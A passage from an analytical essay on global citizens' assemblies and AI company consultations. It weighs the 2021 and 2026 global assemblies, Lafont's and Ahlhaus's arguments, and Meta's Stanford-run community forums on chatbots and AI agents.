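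*How to constitute global citizens' forums* argues that designers should stop treating random selection of members as the unquestioned ideal. It compares four alternatives: choosing members for demographic variety, variety of opinion, their development as participants, or how much the issue affects them. It recommends combining methods to suit the purpose. An assembly on military AI might reserve 30 of 100 places for people from areas of recent conflict and fill the other 70 by a general lottery.

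Reserving places for badly affected people fits the all-affected principle better, especially Warren's version, in which influence rises with what people have at stake. It also weakens the argument for relying on selection by lot, because the group no longer resembles the world's population and someone has to decide who counts as badly affected. Organisers can reduce this problem by reporting the votes of members in reserved places separately from the others' votes.

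### Lafont and blind deference

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont values mini-publics as a help to public debate but opposes letting them make decisions. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that giving them that power would make the political system as a whole less legitimate.

1. People govern themselves only if they can examine and challenge the reasons for the rules they live under.
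2. Members of a mini-public learn things that change their minds, so by the end they no longer think as the public does.
3. If their verdict is binding, everyone else must accept it without having followed the reasoning and without any control over the people who reached it.
4. This is blind deference, and people who defer blindly do not govern themselves.

The second step exposes a tension in the argument for choosing members by lot, because the more the members learn, the less they resemble the people they are supposed to speak for. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of Lafont's book of that name, raises the question of whether the rest of the population can still see the members as people like themselves.

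Defenders reply that deliberation is meant to change participants' opinions, since surveys can already measure what the public thinks when uninformed. They add that people already rely on doctors and journalists, and can learn when to trust a mini-public by reading its reasons and checking them against other sources. This works reasonably well for someone who has time and a published report in her own language, but badly for a nurse who has never heard of the assembly.

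Lafont's objection has less force for outsiders, though, because they rarely have the option of governing themselves instead of deferring to 100 strangers. The analyst in Seoul already has to live with what the Commerce Department decides, and she has no control over the department. The objection has more force for Americans, who would be giving up decisions that their elected government now makes. It also applies when a company tells the nurse that "the world's citizens" approved its policy, as if their agreement were hers.

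An advisory assembly avoids most of the problem, and Lafont suggests some uses for one. Members could challenge a policy the public has accepted too easily, or draw attention to an issue before anyone has formed an opinion on it.

### Members who answer to nobody

Bummel and colleagues, who support global assemblies, acknowledge that the members have no mandate and are not accountable to anyone. If a shopkeeper from Mombasa serves on an assembly and ignores the problems of Kenyan clinics, a nurse at one of those clinics can't vote him out, and the assembly will be over before she learns what he did. Bummel and colleagues conclude that assemblies should only advise.

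Assembly members do not have to win re-election, and the usual defence is that they need this independence to say that a popular policy is wrong. But lobbyists could still try to influence them, and a member from a dictatorship may fear punishment at home for what she says. Organisers can require members to report lobbying and can keep members' names out of the record, although anonymity makes it harder for others to judge what members did.

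Organisers have more power than any member because they choose the question and the experts and write the briefing. Suppose an assembly on the June order is asked "How should the United States prevent the misuse of advanced models?" and hears from four American security officials and one Korean engineer. The members may deliberate perfectly and still never ask whether nationality was a sensible test.

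Several measures can reduce the organisers' influence. Bummel and colleagues say members should be able to call extra speakers. In Denmark's climate assembly, the members chose which themes to prioritise, and in the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent body chosen by lot sets the agenda for later assemblies. A French convention on the end of life gave the minority equal speaking time and equal space in the final recommendations. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues would accept funding only from bodies with no material stake in the technology, which would rule out every AI company. None of these measures removes the organisers' influence entirely, because somebody has to write the first briefing, but they make a slanted briefing easier to detect.

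### Is AI better governed locally?

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think the money for a global assembly would do more good if spent on local and regional public engagement. They argue that no global public authority has "teeth", and that global exercises produce recommendations too broad to carry out, such as the general statements in the 2021 climate declaration. Chwalisz nonetheless supports citizens' assemblies, and founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them.

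They say they do not reject global work, but they claim four advantages for local participation. Local people know how a system works in their own hospitals and schools. Local people also trust a process they can see. Repeated contact can win a community's consent to a technology, which legal compliance alone does not. And a local assembly has time to weigh trade-offs alongside the officials who will act on the result. By their count, one database contains 153 examples of local AI governance.

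National experience gives global mini-publics some support. Ireland's citizens' assembly made recommendations on abortion that went to a referendum in 2018, and voters changed the constitution. But close ties to government do not guarantee influence. The French government says it has fully or partly adopted, or is adopting, 146 of the 149 proposals from its climate convention. Bummel and colleagues cite independent researchers who found that about 75 were only partly implemented.

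Local assemblies are limited in how they can help outsiders, because local authorities govern the use of AI but not its development. An assembly in Nairobi could tell the county's clinics to stop using a chatbot until it passes a test in Swahili, and if enough buyers made the same demand, the company might improve the chatbot. But the assembly could do nothing about a US government order to withdraw the model.

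If participation works best beside the authority that decides, then an assembly on a US AI project should be held in Washington or San Francisco and include the people the project affects, wherever they live. This conclusion follows from the original argument but is not stated in it.

### The boundary assembly

Ahlhaus's *Boundary assembly* proposes an assembly that includes both citizens and non-citizens and has real power. The proposal concerns decisions about political membership, such as who may vote and how immigrants become citizens. Parliaments have an interest in these matters because the decisions determine who will elect the next parliament, and the people kept out have no representative in parliament.

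Ahlhaus would move some of these decisions from parliament to a permanent assembly whose members serve for about a year. Half would come by lot from all citizens, including those living abroad. The other half would come from non-citizens living in the country, with or without legal papers. Foreigners abroad would not be eligible at first, though they could comment on drafts online. Ahlhaus recognises that this leaves out some people the rules bind, such as someone taking language classes abroad to qualify for citizenship, and expects later assemblies to revisit the question.

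So the nurse in Nairobi and the analyst in Seoul would have no place, while the Korean engineer in San Francisco might.

The assembly would make binding decisions only on a short list of questions that a democracy could reasonably answer in different ways, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, whether resident foreigners should vote, and whether to require a citizenship test. On other membership questions, it could only investigate, criticise and start debates.

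Ahlhaus considers four ways to divide the places between citizens and non-citizens: in proportion to population, with a citizen majority, with a non-citizen majority, or equally. Proportional division would leave non-citizens easy to outvote in most countries. Ahlhaus puts their share of the United States population at 15%, but that is closer to the share born abroad, many of whom have become citizens. Non-citizens make up about 7%. Ahlhaus prefers equal numbers because neither side could then win without persuading someone on the other.

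Part of the reasoning applies to AI. When the Commerce Department sorted users by nationality, it was judging a dispute between Americans and foreigners while answering only to Americans, much as a parliament answers only to existing voters when it decides who else may vote. But access to a model differs from membership of a country, and mistakes about access can be dangerous, so a binding vote on Mythos 5 would be hard to defend even to people who would accept one on the voting age.

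### How many Americans?

The simplest option for an assembly on a US AI project is to give Americans no seats. They already elect the government that can overrule the companies, and every seat they take is one fewer for people who have no vote. But an assembly without Americans would never test its ideas on the people who would have to accept them, and the US government could dismiss the result as foreign demands.

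A draw by population gives Americans about 4 of 100 places. If members talk in 20 groups of five, at least 16 groups will have no American. With 20 Americans, every group could have one, and other countries' chances of a place would fall only modestly. Kenya's, for example, would fall from about 50% to 44%.

Equal numbers of Americans and outsiders, as in the boundary assembly, would weaken outsiders' representation further. Kenya's chance of having a member would fall to about 30%, and each American would have about 23 times the weight of an outsider. Americans would also find it easier to form a majority. If all fifty voted together, they would need only one outsider, whereas the outsiders, who come from dozens of countries with conflicting interests, would seldom vote as a bloc.

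About 20 Americans seems a sensible number for an assembly that only advises. Its purpose is to find out what outsiders think after hearing the American case, so it needs enough Americans to make that case in every group. Americans could fairly ask for more places if the assembly's decisions were binding on them too, and equal numbers would then be easier to justify.

Outsiders might also meet on their own first. Ahlhaus cites research in which disadvantaged groups developed their own arguments better when they met separately, and recommends alternating separate and mixed discussions. A Korean and a Kenyan may discover that they want different things from the US government, and it is better for them to learn this before they meet with Americans.

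The organisers should publish the outsiders' and Americans' votes separately. Suppose 64 of the 80 outsiders and 8 of the 20 Americans want the government to give 30 days' notice before it cuts off a foreign public agency. A combined total of 72% would hide that most of the Americans disagreed. With only 20 Americans, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the government would also need to poll its own voters to find out whether they would accept the notice period.

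## The Global Assembly of 2021 and its successor

The first global citizens' assembly met online in late 2021 to discuss climate change, and a successor met in early 2026 to discuss food. Neither dealt with AI, but they are the best evidence of what happens when organisers draw about 100 people from the whole world and ask governments to listen to them. A loose group of specialists in public participation started the 2021 assembly without a request from any government or UN body. They planned to present the members' proposals at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November.

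### From 100 points on a map to 100 people

According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers chose locations by lottery on 24 June 2021. An algorithm picked 100 points on the globe using NASA data on where people live, so a point was far more likely to land in Bangladesh than in the Sahara. A cap kept the most populous countries from getting more than their share of the points.

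*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) lists where the points fell. China and India had 18 each, the United States had 5, South Korea had 1, and the other 58 fell in 45 more countries. The analyst in Seoul would therefore have had a compatriot in the assembly, but the nurse in Nairobi would not, because no points fell in Kenya. There were also none in Mexico or Japan, which each have more than 120 million people, or in Haiti or the Pacific islands, which climate change threatens badly.

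The organisers then looked for a library, community centre or similar group within 200 kilometres of each point to act as its host. Each host had to find several people willing to take part, ideally by knocking on doors at random and approaching people in the street (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). From the resulting 675 candidates, a second lottery drew one person for each point, so that the group matched the world's population by sex, age, education and opinion on climate change.

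The match was very close on those measures. Half the members were women, 32% had left school before they were 12 or had never gone, and 60% thought climate change was a global crisis, against a target of 59% taken from UN data. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 70 of the 100 members earned $10 a day or less; people that poor rarely get to speak at a UN summit.

The assembly chose locations by lottery, but hosts often did not recruit people near them at random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, yet some members told the evaluators that they knew their hosts from language courses or work, and others called them friends. Covid rules made door-knocking impossible in many places, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. One host in a Latin American city thought it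 dangerous to recruit passers-by and said that candidates had to come from people one already knew.

Curato and colleagues reasonably suggest that an impersonal lottery is impossible in some close-knit communities. But someone who already knows a campaign group is likely to be more sympathetic to its causes than her neighbours are, so the members probably resembled the world's population less in their outlook than in their recorded characteristics.

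### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met for 68 hours in all between 7 October and 18 December. Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' summary of their own report, reports that 99 people took part and 98 finished. One dropout is very few for 11 weeks of three-hour sessions, which were often held late in the evening.

The organisers raised $972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, with £100,000 from the Scottish Government. All the funders accepted that they would have no influence over the assembly. The target had been $1.2 million, and the shortfall left less money for the "community assemblies", shorter meetings that anyone could hold with the same materials. About 1,300 people in at least 41 countries took part in these meetings.

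Each member received $600, which is two months' income for someone living on $10 a day, though some members had to spend it on equipment or on finding a safe place to go online. Payments to members came to about $60,000, or 6% of the budget. Most of the rest presumably went to the people who made the meetings possible, since every member had a host and most had a translator.

A committee of nine experts chose the question, which was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The committee also advised on the speakers and the briefing booklet. Robert Watson, a former chair of the UN's panel of climate scientists, led it.

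Members mostly worked in groups of four to six people from nearby time zones. Each group had a facilitator and a notetaker, and all the members met on Saturdays. They spent the first two weeks learning about climate change and possible responses. They then had from 21 to 30 October to write the first version of their conclusions, the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. After watching COP26 they revised it, and a majority approved the final text on 18 December.

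The Declaration makes seven main points.

1. Governments and people should uphold the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, and citizens should help to monitor it.
2. Countries and companies should carry responsibility according to their means and their past emissions.
3. People at all levels should take part in climate decisions, especially people from the countries that did least to cause the problem and suffer most from it.
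4. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights should include a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment.
5. The law should protect nature from ecocide, meaning its mass destruction.
6. Schools and governments should teach people about climate change.
7. Poorer people and countries should have support during a gradual change to clean energy.

Few people at a climate summit would object to most of these points, which is part of the problem. They set no dates or amounts, and a summit could not have enacted some of them. The Universal Declaration, for instance, is the responsibility of the UN General Assembly.

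### More learning than argument

The evaluation by Curato and colleagues draws on 48 interviews, 56 news articles, transcripts, direct observation, and surveys of members before, during and after the assembly. The evaluators interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, such as people in conflict zones or with poor internet connections, so the difficulties they describe may have been less common among other members.

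The evaluators had some ties to the project. Nicole Curato, the lead author, had chaired one of its advisory committees, and another evaluator had taken notes in one of the small groups. Their main institution, the University of Canberra, was a founding partner. The organisers call the evaluation "external", by which the evaluators mean that none of them had designed the assembly or made decisions for it. Several of them had also promoted citizens' assemblies elsewhere. They had little reason to exaggerate the assembly's failures, so I trust their criticisms more than their praise.

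Their first criticism is that members learned a lot but deliberated little. Many members had joined in order to learn, and they described the assembly as a class or a training course. They treated the facilitators as teachers, and some facilitators acted like teachers, reading the booklet aloud and then asking each person in turn for an answer. Most experts appeared in recorded videos, and members had one chance to question two experts live in a full session. A member from central Africa said that only the experts and facilitators could be trusted for answers, not the others in the group.

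Members were also very polite. One from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal power station on their home island, but kept quiet because the group included a Chinese member. Separate national panels would never have brought the two together, but in this case meeting made the complaint harder to voice. A Korean member might similarly keep quiet about the June order to avoid offending a friendly American.

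A law against ecocide became one of the Declaration's main proposals, but the discussion of it had the same weakness. The groups justified the law by general principles such as fairness and did not look closely at whether it would work or what it would mean in practice.

### Which views were missing

The evaluators sorted what members said in small groups by the kinds of argument found in public debate on climate change. Most statements assumed that new technology and better policy could solve the problem within the present economic system. Some members called for justice between rich and poor countries. Hardly anyone attacked economic growth, and nobody denied that the climate was changing. Members also said little about adapting to changes already happening.

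The absence of denial seems odd, because the organisers had deliberately chosen members so that 32% did not think climate change was a global crisis. Some of these members may have changed their minds, and others may have thought it rude to disagree. But the recruitment question was probably a poor measure of denial. Many members said in interviews that they had known too little about climate change to give a meaningful answer, and others could have accepted the science but considered poverty the greater crisis.

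Curato and colleagues suspect that the expert committee narrowed the debate. The committee chose to focus on what could be done within five years, so it set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich countries should shrink their economies. Arguments that were rare in the committee's meetings were also rare among the assembly's members.

This is only a correlation, and it is not very convincing for degrowth, since farmers in Bihar might never have raised an idea that circulates mainly among academics and activists. It is much more convincing for adaptation, because most of the members interviewed had lived through severe effects of climate change, such as floods and droughts, and seemingly had every reason to discuss coping with them. If they hardly did so over 68 hours, the agenda is the most likely explanation. A committee appointed to keep an AI assembly accurate could unintentionally narrow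 its discussion in the same way.

### Language, electricity and control

The organisers ran the assembly in English, and 64% of members needed a translator. Translation quality varied widely. Members would speak for several minutes, and the translator would then give the group a single sentence that left out their stories. A South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed that the man translating for a Hindi-speaking woman was giving opinions she had not expressed. Several members said they felt intimidated and that English speakers seemed to dominate.

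In mid-November the facilitators asked members to compare the Declaration with what governments had agreed in Glasgow. One English speaker, who had followed the summit in the news, objected that this was unfair because others had to work from a machine translation on the spot. The facilitator gave the group more time, which helped, but the members who depended most on translation were still the least able to check whether governments had listened to them.

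Most of the members interviewed had trouble with their internet connection. Hosts lent them tablets and microphones and kept offices open late, and some members borrowed generators. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member living in a conflict zone in central Africa asked the translator to come to the house, to avoid breaking a curfew. Online meetings save on flights and visas, but they shift some of the expense and effort to the members with the fewest resources.

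Organisers mostly based in the Global North had the final say. About 85% of members came from outside Europe and North America, but six of the ten people in the central team were based in Europe, with three in Africa and one in Asia. This team had chosen climate change as the topic, and it made the operational decisions. Nine regional partners found and supported the hosts, and one of these partners said they were "the face of the Global Assembly" but had no part in its decisions. The central team listened to suggestions from the small-group facilitators, and some groups switched from complicated software to simpler visuals because most members were joining on their phones.

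The assembly also had no independent board to hear complaints. In a few cases, a host failed to pass on money for equipment, or a member did not receive the promised payment. The organisers blamed some delays on banking restrictions and assured everyone that they would be paid. An assembly meant to give the unheard a voice would have benefited from an ombudsperson, since unpaid members could complain only to the people running the project.

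### What happened at COP26

The organisers presented the Declaration, which was still a draft, in Glasgow on 1 November 2021, the first day of events. By then governments had largely settled their positions. One organiser told the researchers that it was hard to claim any real effect on climate policy, since "the negotiation happened well in advance".

Conway-Lamb and colleagues found that neither the summit nor any individual government formally endorsed the recommendations, and that delegations seldom mentioned the assembly. All six researchers had worked on the evaluation and used its data, so their article does not independently confirm the evaluation's findings. But their conclusion is not what many people in their field had hoped for, and the organisers largely accept it.

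The assembly received a good deal of praise. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a practical demonstration that "solidarity and people power" could speed up action. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, spoke at the launch. Assembly representatives appeared at five events in the area for accredited participants, outside the negotiating rooms, and at two in the public area.

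Guterres endorsed the assembly in October, before the Declaration was published, so he was praising the exercise rather than its proposals. Alok Sharma, the British minister who presided over the summit, said that he and his colleagues were committed to bringing "the voice of global citizens into the heart of COP26". This came close to consultative cover, but Sharma was describing the conference, not using the assembly to defend what governments agreed there.

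At the start, about 70% of the members who answered a survey expected the assembly to make "considerable" or "a lot of" difference. After COP26, just over 50% did. The organisers' summary reports that 94% of members thought at the end that the assembly could make a difference, but this includes those who answered "some". Both results are accurate, but the drop is more useful because it shows how members' expectations changed after they had watched governments respond. One member called the text "just one more great declaration of intent".

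### The price of independence

The organisers wanted some connection between the assembly and the summit, which they called "docking", like one spacecraft joining another. Their advisory group included officials from the UN climate body and the British and Scottish governments. But they also wanted to stay independent, and Conway-Lamb and colleagues argue that this weakened the assembly's link to decision-makers.

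1. The organisers feared that powerful institutions would take the assembly over, so they did not actively seek a formal endorsement from the UN climate body.
2. With no institution asking for advice on a particular decision, the expert committee was free to set a very broad question. Its members thought that citizens should give moral guidance and leave the details to specialists.
3. The organisers avoided steering the discussion, even towards subjects that governments were about to negotiate.
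4. The members therefore produced general principles that did not match any item on the summit's agenda.
5. Nobody in the negotiations had a duty to answer, and it was easy to ignore proposals that called for no particular decision.

Coal is the clearest example of the third step. The organisers knew it would matter in Glasgow and discussed whether to encourage members to cover it in the Declaration, but decided that would be interfering. Some members disagreed about how quickly to phase out coal, yet none of the Declaration's seven main points mentions it. In the summit's last hours, governments argued over whether to promise to "phase out" coal or only to "phase it down". A clear view from 100 people, 36 of them from China and India, might have been worth quoting.

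Independence was one of several causes. Funding arrived late, so the organisers had to work out how to influence the summit while running the assembly. They also knew little about climate diplomacy. As one of them said, "We are governance people, not climate people." Even a precise, well-timed proposal on coal might have failed, since governments had strong economic reasons for their positions.

I think the organisers gave up more than they needed to in order to stay independent. They could have refused the UN's money and its choice of question and still asked for a reply to each recommendation. They might not have got one, because institutions were reluctant to endorse something that had never been tried, though they became easier to deal with once the sessions had begun.

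The organisers had expected institutions to ignore citizens unless pressured, so they planned to create pressure through publicity and allies. This mostly failed too. The evaluators found 56 online articles in English, nearly all of them favourable, and the assembly's Twitter account had 2,225 followers. The organisers supplied 34% of the views reported in the articles, and the members only 8%. Few campaign groups had heard of the assembly. Conway-Lamb and colleagues conclude that it was too distant from the summit to shape the talks and too keen on official recognition to disrupt them.

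### A proof of concept?

The organisers' main reply is that the 2021 assembly was a prototype. Nobody had run a global citizens' assembly before, so they first had to show that it was possible. One organiser said the year was about "the quality of the process itself" and not about having a high impact straight away.

The organisers' defence that 2021 was a prototype has some merit. They recruited people in 49 countries during a pandemic, kept almost all of them to the end, and got an agreed text from a group that shared no language, for less than a million dollars. Some sceptics would have expected each of these efforts to fail. An article published on the day of the launch already called 2021 the "prototyping year", so the organisers did not invent the defence afterwards.

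But the organizers had promised more elsewhere. The first page of their website said the assembly was meant "to influence COP 26", and they later admitted that they had given members "overly optimistic expectations". Members gave up sleep and sometimes wages because of those expectations. A proof of concept should also test the part most likely to fail. National assemblies had shown long before 2021 that ordinary people could discuss difficult policy. It was less certain that governments would change anything in response to people who could not vote for them, and the prototype provided no encouraging evidence that they would.

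In the final survey, 97% of respondents called the experience valuable to them personally, and the share with little or no interest in politics fell from 49% to 29%. One member went to work for an environmental organisation. These are real benefits, though members might have gained several of them from a good adult education course.

### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

The second assembly had more official support. The Coalition for a Global Citizens' Assembly, which includes governments as well as campaign groups, organised it. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, the assembly was part of an effort by Brazil, which presided over COP30, to add a "Citizens' Track" to climate talks. The table compares the two assemblies. Most of the 2026 details come from Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

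| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 planned, from 49 countries | 105, from about 60 countries and territories |
| Lottery of places | Weighted by population | Weighted by population, with slightly more places for regions that climate change threatens |
| Time | 68 hours over 11 weeks | 42 hours over 8 weeks |
| Subject | The whole climate and ecological crisis | How to grow, share and eat food while tackling climate change |
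| Government link | An informal advisory group | Brazil's COP30 presidency |
| Result | A declaration with seven main points | 22 "calls to action" |
| Timing | Draft presented on the first day of COP26 | Finished nearly eight months before COP31 |

Several of these changes respond to criticisms of the first assembly. Curato and colleagues had suggested giving more weight to the places worst affected, and had pointed out that a broad question leads to broad answers. The new process also required members to consider who would gain and lose from each approach before writing recommendations. The 2021 groups had not done this for ecocide.

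The result was much more specific than the 2021 Declaration. The members wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods instead of the amount produced. They called for countries to protect forests and phase down industrial livestock farming, and they rejected the idea that the burden should fall on shoppers to choose differently. A finance ministry could estimate the cost of the subsidy proposal, and an opponent could explain what is wrong with it. They could do neither with most of the Declaration.

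These details come from *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, who helped to organise both assemblies. He reports that every call passed with at least 85% support, or at least 90 of the 105 members if everyone voted. Support for the position on forests and livestock shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, including among people from livestock-farming communities, and Wilson writes that nobody engineered this change.

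Perhaps nobody did, but an organiser's word is weak evidence of that. A large shift would be expected if members weighed good evidence, but also if most of the speakers leaned one way. Agreement of 85% on 22 proposals about food, in a group that included people from major agricultural exporters and small island states, could mean that members found real common ground. It could also mean that they were as reluctant to offend one another as the members in 2021. An independent evaluation with access to the recordings, or a breakdown of the votes by region, could help to distinguish these explanations.

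Having Brazil's government as a partner helped less than it might have, because the members first met two months after Brazil hosted COP30 in November 2025. By the next summit, Brazil was handing over the presidency. Brazil's support also did not oblige it or anyone else to reply to the 22 calls.

Both assemblies took about six months from the lottery of places to the final vote. That is quick for a project on this scale, but far too slow for a decision like the June order. An assembly could have helped the Korean organisations only if it had already recommended a general rule on cutting off foreign users.

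### From the 22 calls to COP31

The organisers shared the calls with journalists, scientists and policymakers at London Climate Action Week in June 2026. They also published a series of papers on farming, cities, health and identity. *The Global Citizens' Assembly Deep Dives* explains that these papers combine the calls with an analysis of more than 7,000 other public participation exercises.

The combination may make the findings look more solid, but it also softens them. In Mehr Demokratie's summary, the four directions from this wider work include putting farming communities "at the centre of transition" and connecting health policy with food policy. None of the four mentions livestock or the share of subsidies. An official who read only those would miss the two proposals a farm lobby is most likely to oppose, and would have trouble telling which ideas came from the 105 members and which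 came from the organisers' other sources.

COP31 took place in Antalya, Türkiye, and FAO's *Climate Change* gives its dates as 9 to 20 November 2026. The organisers had aimed to feed the calls into the UN climate process, but it is unclear whether any delegation took them up at the summit. Two weeks after the summit, it is too early to call the assembly a success or a failure.

A mention in a speech would prove little, just as the praise in Glasgow proved little. It would be better evidence if a government that had not supported the three-quarters rule on subsidies before March proposed it in Antalya and cited the assembly as a reason. But a climate summit may be the wrong place to look for the assembly's influence, because national parliaments and the European Union set farm subsidies. The assembly's calls would have to persuade lawmakers in Brasília, Brussels and Washington, where few of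 the 105 members have a vote.

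## Global consultations run by AI companies

The assemblies of 2021 and 2026 had to look for someone to act on their advice. An AI company that runs a consultation can act on the results itself by changing the model it trains. Companies can also afford much larger samples than the organisers of a citizens' assembly. But they choose the topic, and nobody can make them respond to the results.

### Meta and the metaverse, 2022

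Meta runs deliberative polls, which it calls community forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It started in 2022 with a pilot in which 257 people in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States discussed climate misinformation. That December it held a far larger forum on bullying in the metaverse, the virtual-reality spaces it was then promoting.

More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in the first Global Deliberative Poll, held over a weekend in 23 languages, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. The sample represented the world's social media users outside China. Participants considered 56 proposals that Meta or another platform could carry out, with a briefing that gave arguments for and against each. In the small groups, software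 managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet participants to speak. The groups then put questions to panels of experts.

The hardest proposals concerned members-only spaces, where people may expect privacy. Support rose from 59% to 71% for giving platforms access to video from these spaces, and from 67% to 78% for making creators take a moderation course after repeated bullying. Participants were less keen on severe penalties, and only 43% wanted platforms to remove such spaces, up from 39%. A control group of similar size filled in the same questionnaires without any discussion, so that researchers could separate the effect of the weekend from that of anything else people had heard that month.

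No such comparison exists for Meta's own decisions. At the end of the forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in one product decision, which was to add mute assist to the tools for creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. Mute assist detects speech automatically in public worlds. This is the most specific claim of influence that Meta makes for any of its forums. It may well be true, but Meta is the only source for it, and the company's harassment problem gave it other reasons to build a muting tool. The tool also did not change members-only spaces.

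### Chatbots in four countries, 2023

In the next forum, held in October 2023, 1,545 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide AI chatbots. Meta had promised only, in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), that the resulting principles could help inform its systems.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Participants spent one weekend on 38 proposals. Each country's groups met separately, in their own language, so Brazilians and Germans, for example, never deliberated together. A reporter for Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The first speaker saw no problem and mentioned the film *Her*.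 Another found the idea creepy, but added that it might be less harmful than prostitution. This exchange was livelier than most in the 2021 Global Assembly, though it comes from only one group.

The table shows the percentage in favour of five proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
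| They use them if the user knows | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| They use them if the user knows and can delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Chatbots offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Chatbots are as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |

Discussion made people less tolerant of secret record-keeping in every country, and keener on being able to delete the record.

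Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative of the four populations, which seems too strong. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, and fewer than one in ten took part. Weighting corrected for age, sex and education, but not for interest in the subject. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Four months later, a Pew Research Center survey found that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Pew asked only about ChatGPT, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who had not used chatbots were generally more cautious about the proposals, so the participants were probably more favorable to AI than the public was.

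### What Meta did with the 2023 results

Meta and Stanford published the results in April 2024. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer, a Meta governance director, wrote that teams were reviewing the findings because "they can help plan for future work". The post also reported that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That figure appears to come from a quiz. In the Stanford report, 20.5 points is the largest gain in correct answers about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate. The largest change of opinion on any proposal was about 16 points. Broxmeyer also wrote that support for letting chatbots use past conversations rose if people were informed. Support rose on average but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. These discrepancies are small, but someone who read only Meta's summary would not have noticed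 them.

By March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with guiding features such as user notifications, informing the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helping a team choose a more neutral default for its AI agents. The first two are weak evidence of influence, because at least two-thirds of participants in each country favoured memory with notice before the weekend began. Meta could have learned this from an ordinary opinion poll. The neutral default is stronger evidence because the team chose between real options and its choice matches what participants wanted. After discussion, at least 65% in each country thought chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default.

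Romance is a harder test because a chatbot that flirts may keep people using it longer. More than 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to stick to friendship. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage.

The forum's answers on romance were somewhat inconsistent. About 37% of participants in each country would have let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, and 64% of Brazilians would have let people use chatbots however they liked within the law. But none of this supports chatbot romance with children, and by Meta's own account, participants stressed the needs of vulnerable users. Meta had no duty to answer the forum, so it never had to explain how its internal rules came to contradict participants'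 views.

In September 2023, a month before the forum, Meta announced a chatbot and 28 AI characters with their own personalities, some played by celebrities. Participants could say how humanlike such characters should be, but Meta had already decided to make them. Social Media Today later contrasted the participants' wish to know when they are talking to a bot with Meta's plan to fill Facebook and Instagram with AI profiles.

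### Five countries and no Americans, 2024

In October 2024 Meta consulted 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. All the participants lived outside the United States, where Meta is based. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they considered 19 proposals and met by country, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. The forum therefore used none of Nigeria's indigenous languages and excluded Indians who speak neither English nor Hindi.

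Participants were willing to let AI agents remember earlier conversations if users could see and control what was kept. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standard ones. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without telling the user.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports these findings but does not name any product that changed. It says the public in these regions "supports a vision for personalized AI", and then describes a future of "personal superintelligence". Meta's chief executive announced that strategy in July 2025, nine months after the forum. People who said in 2024 that an agent should remember their preferences were not endorsing superintelligence. This comes close to consultative cover, and would be cover if Meta used the forum to defend the strategy against critics.

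Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would disclose more about how it acted on results, and that the lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded. Meta has partly kept its promise to disclose more. By March 2026, it listed effects for the 2022 and 2023 forums but none for the 2024 forum.

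Meta may also have gained customers from these consultations, a benefit it did not advertise. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after it. In 2023, the share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country, and more participants came to think that AI had a positive effect. Learning about a product naturally makes people curious to try it, but a consultation that turns some sceptics into customers is worth more to a company than the opinions alone.

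### Six companies, two countries, 2025

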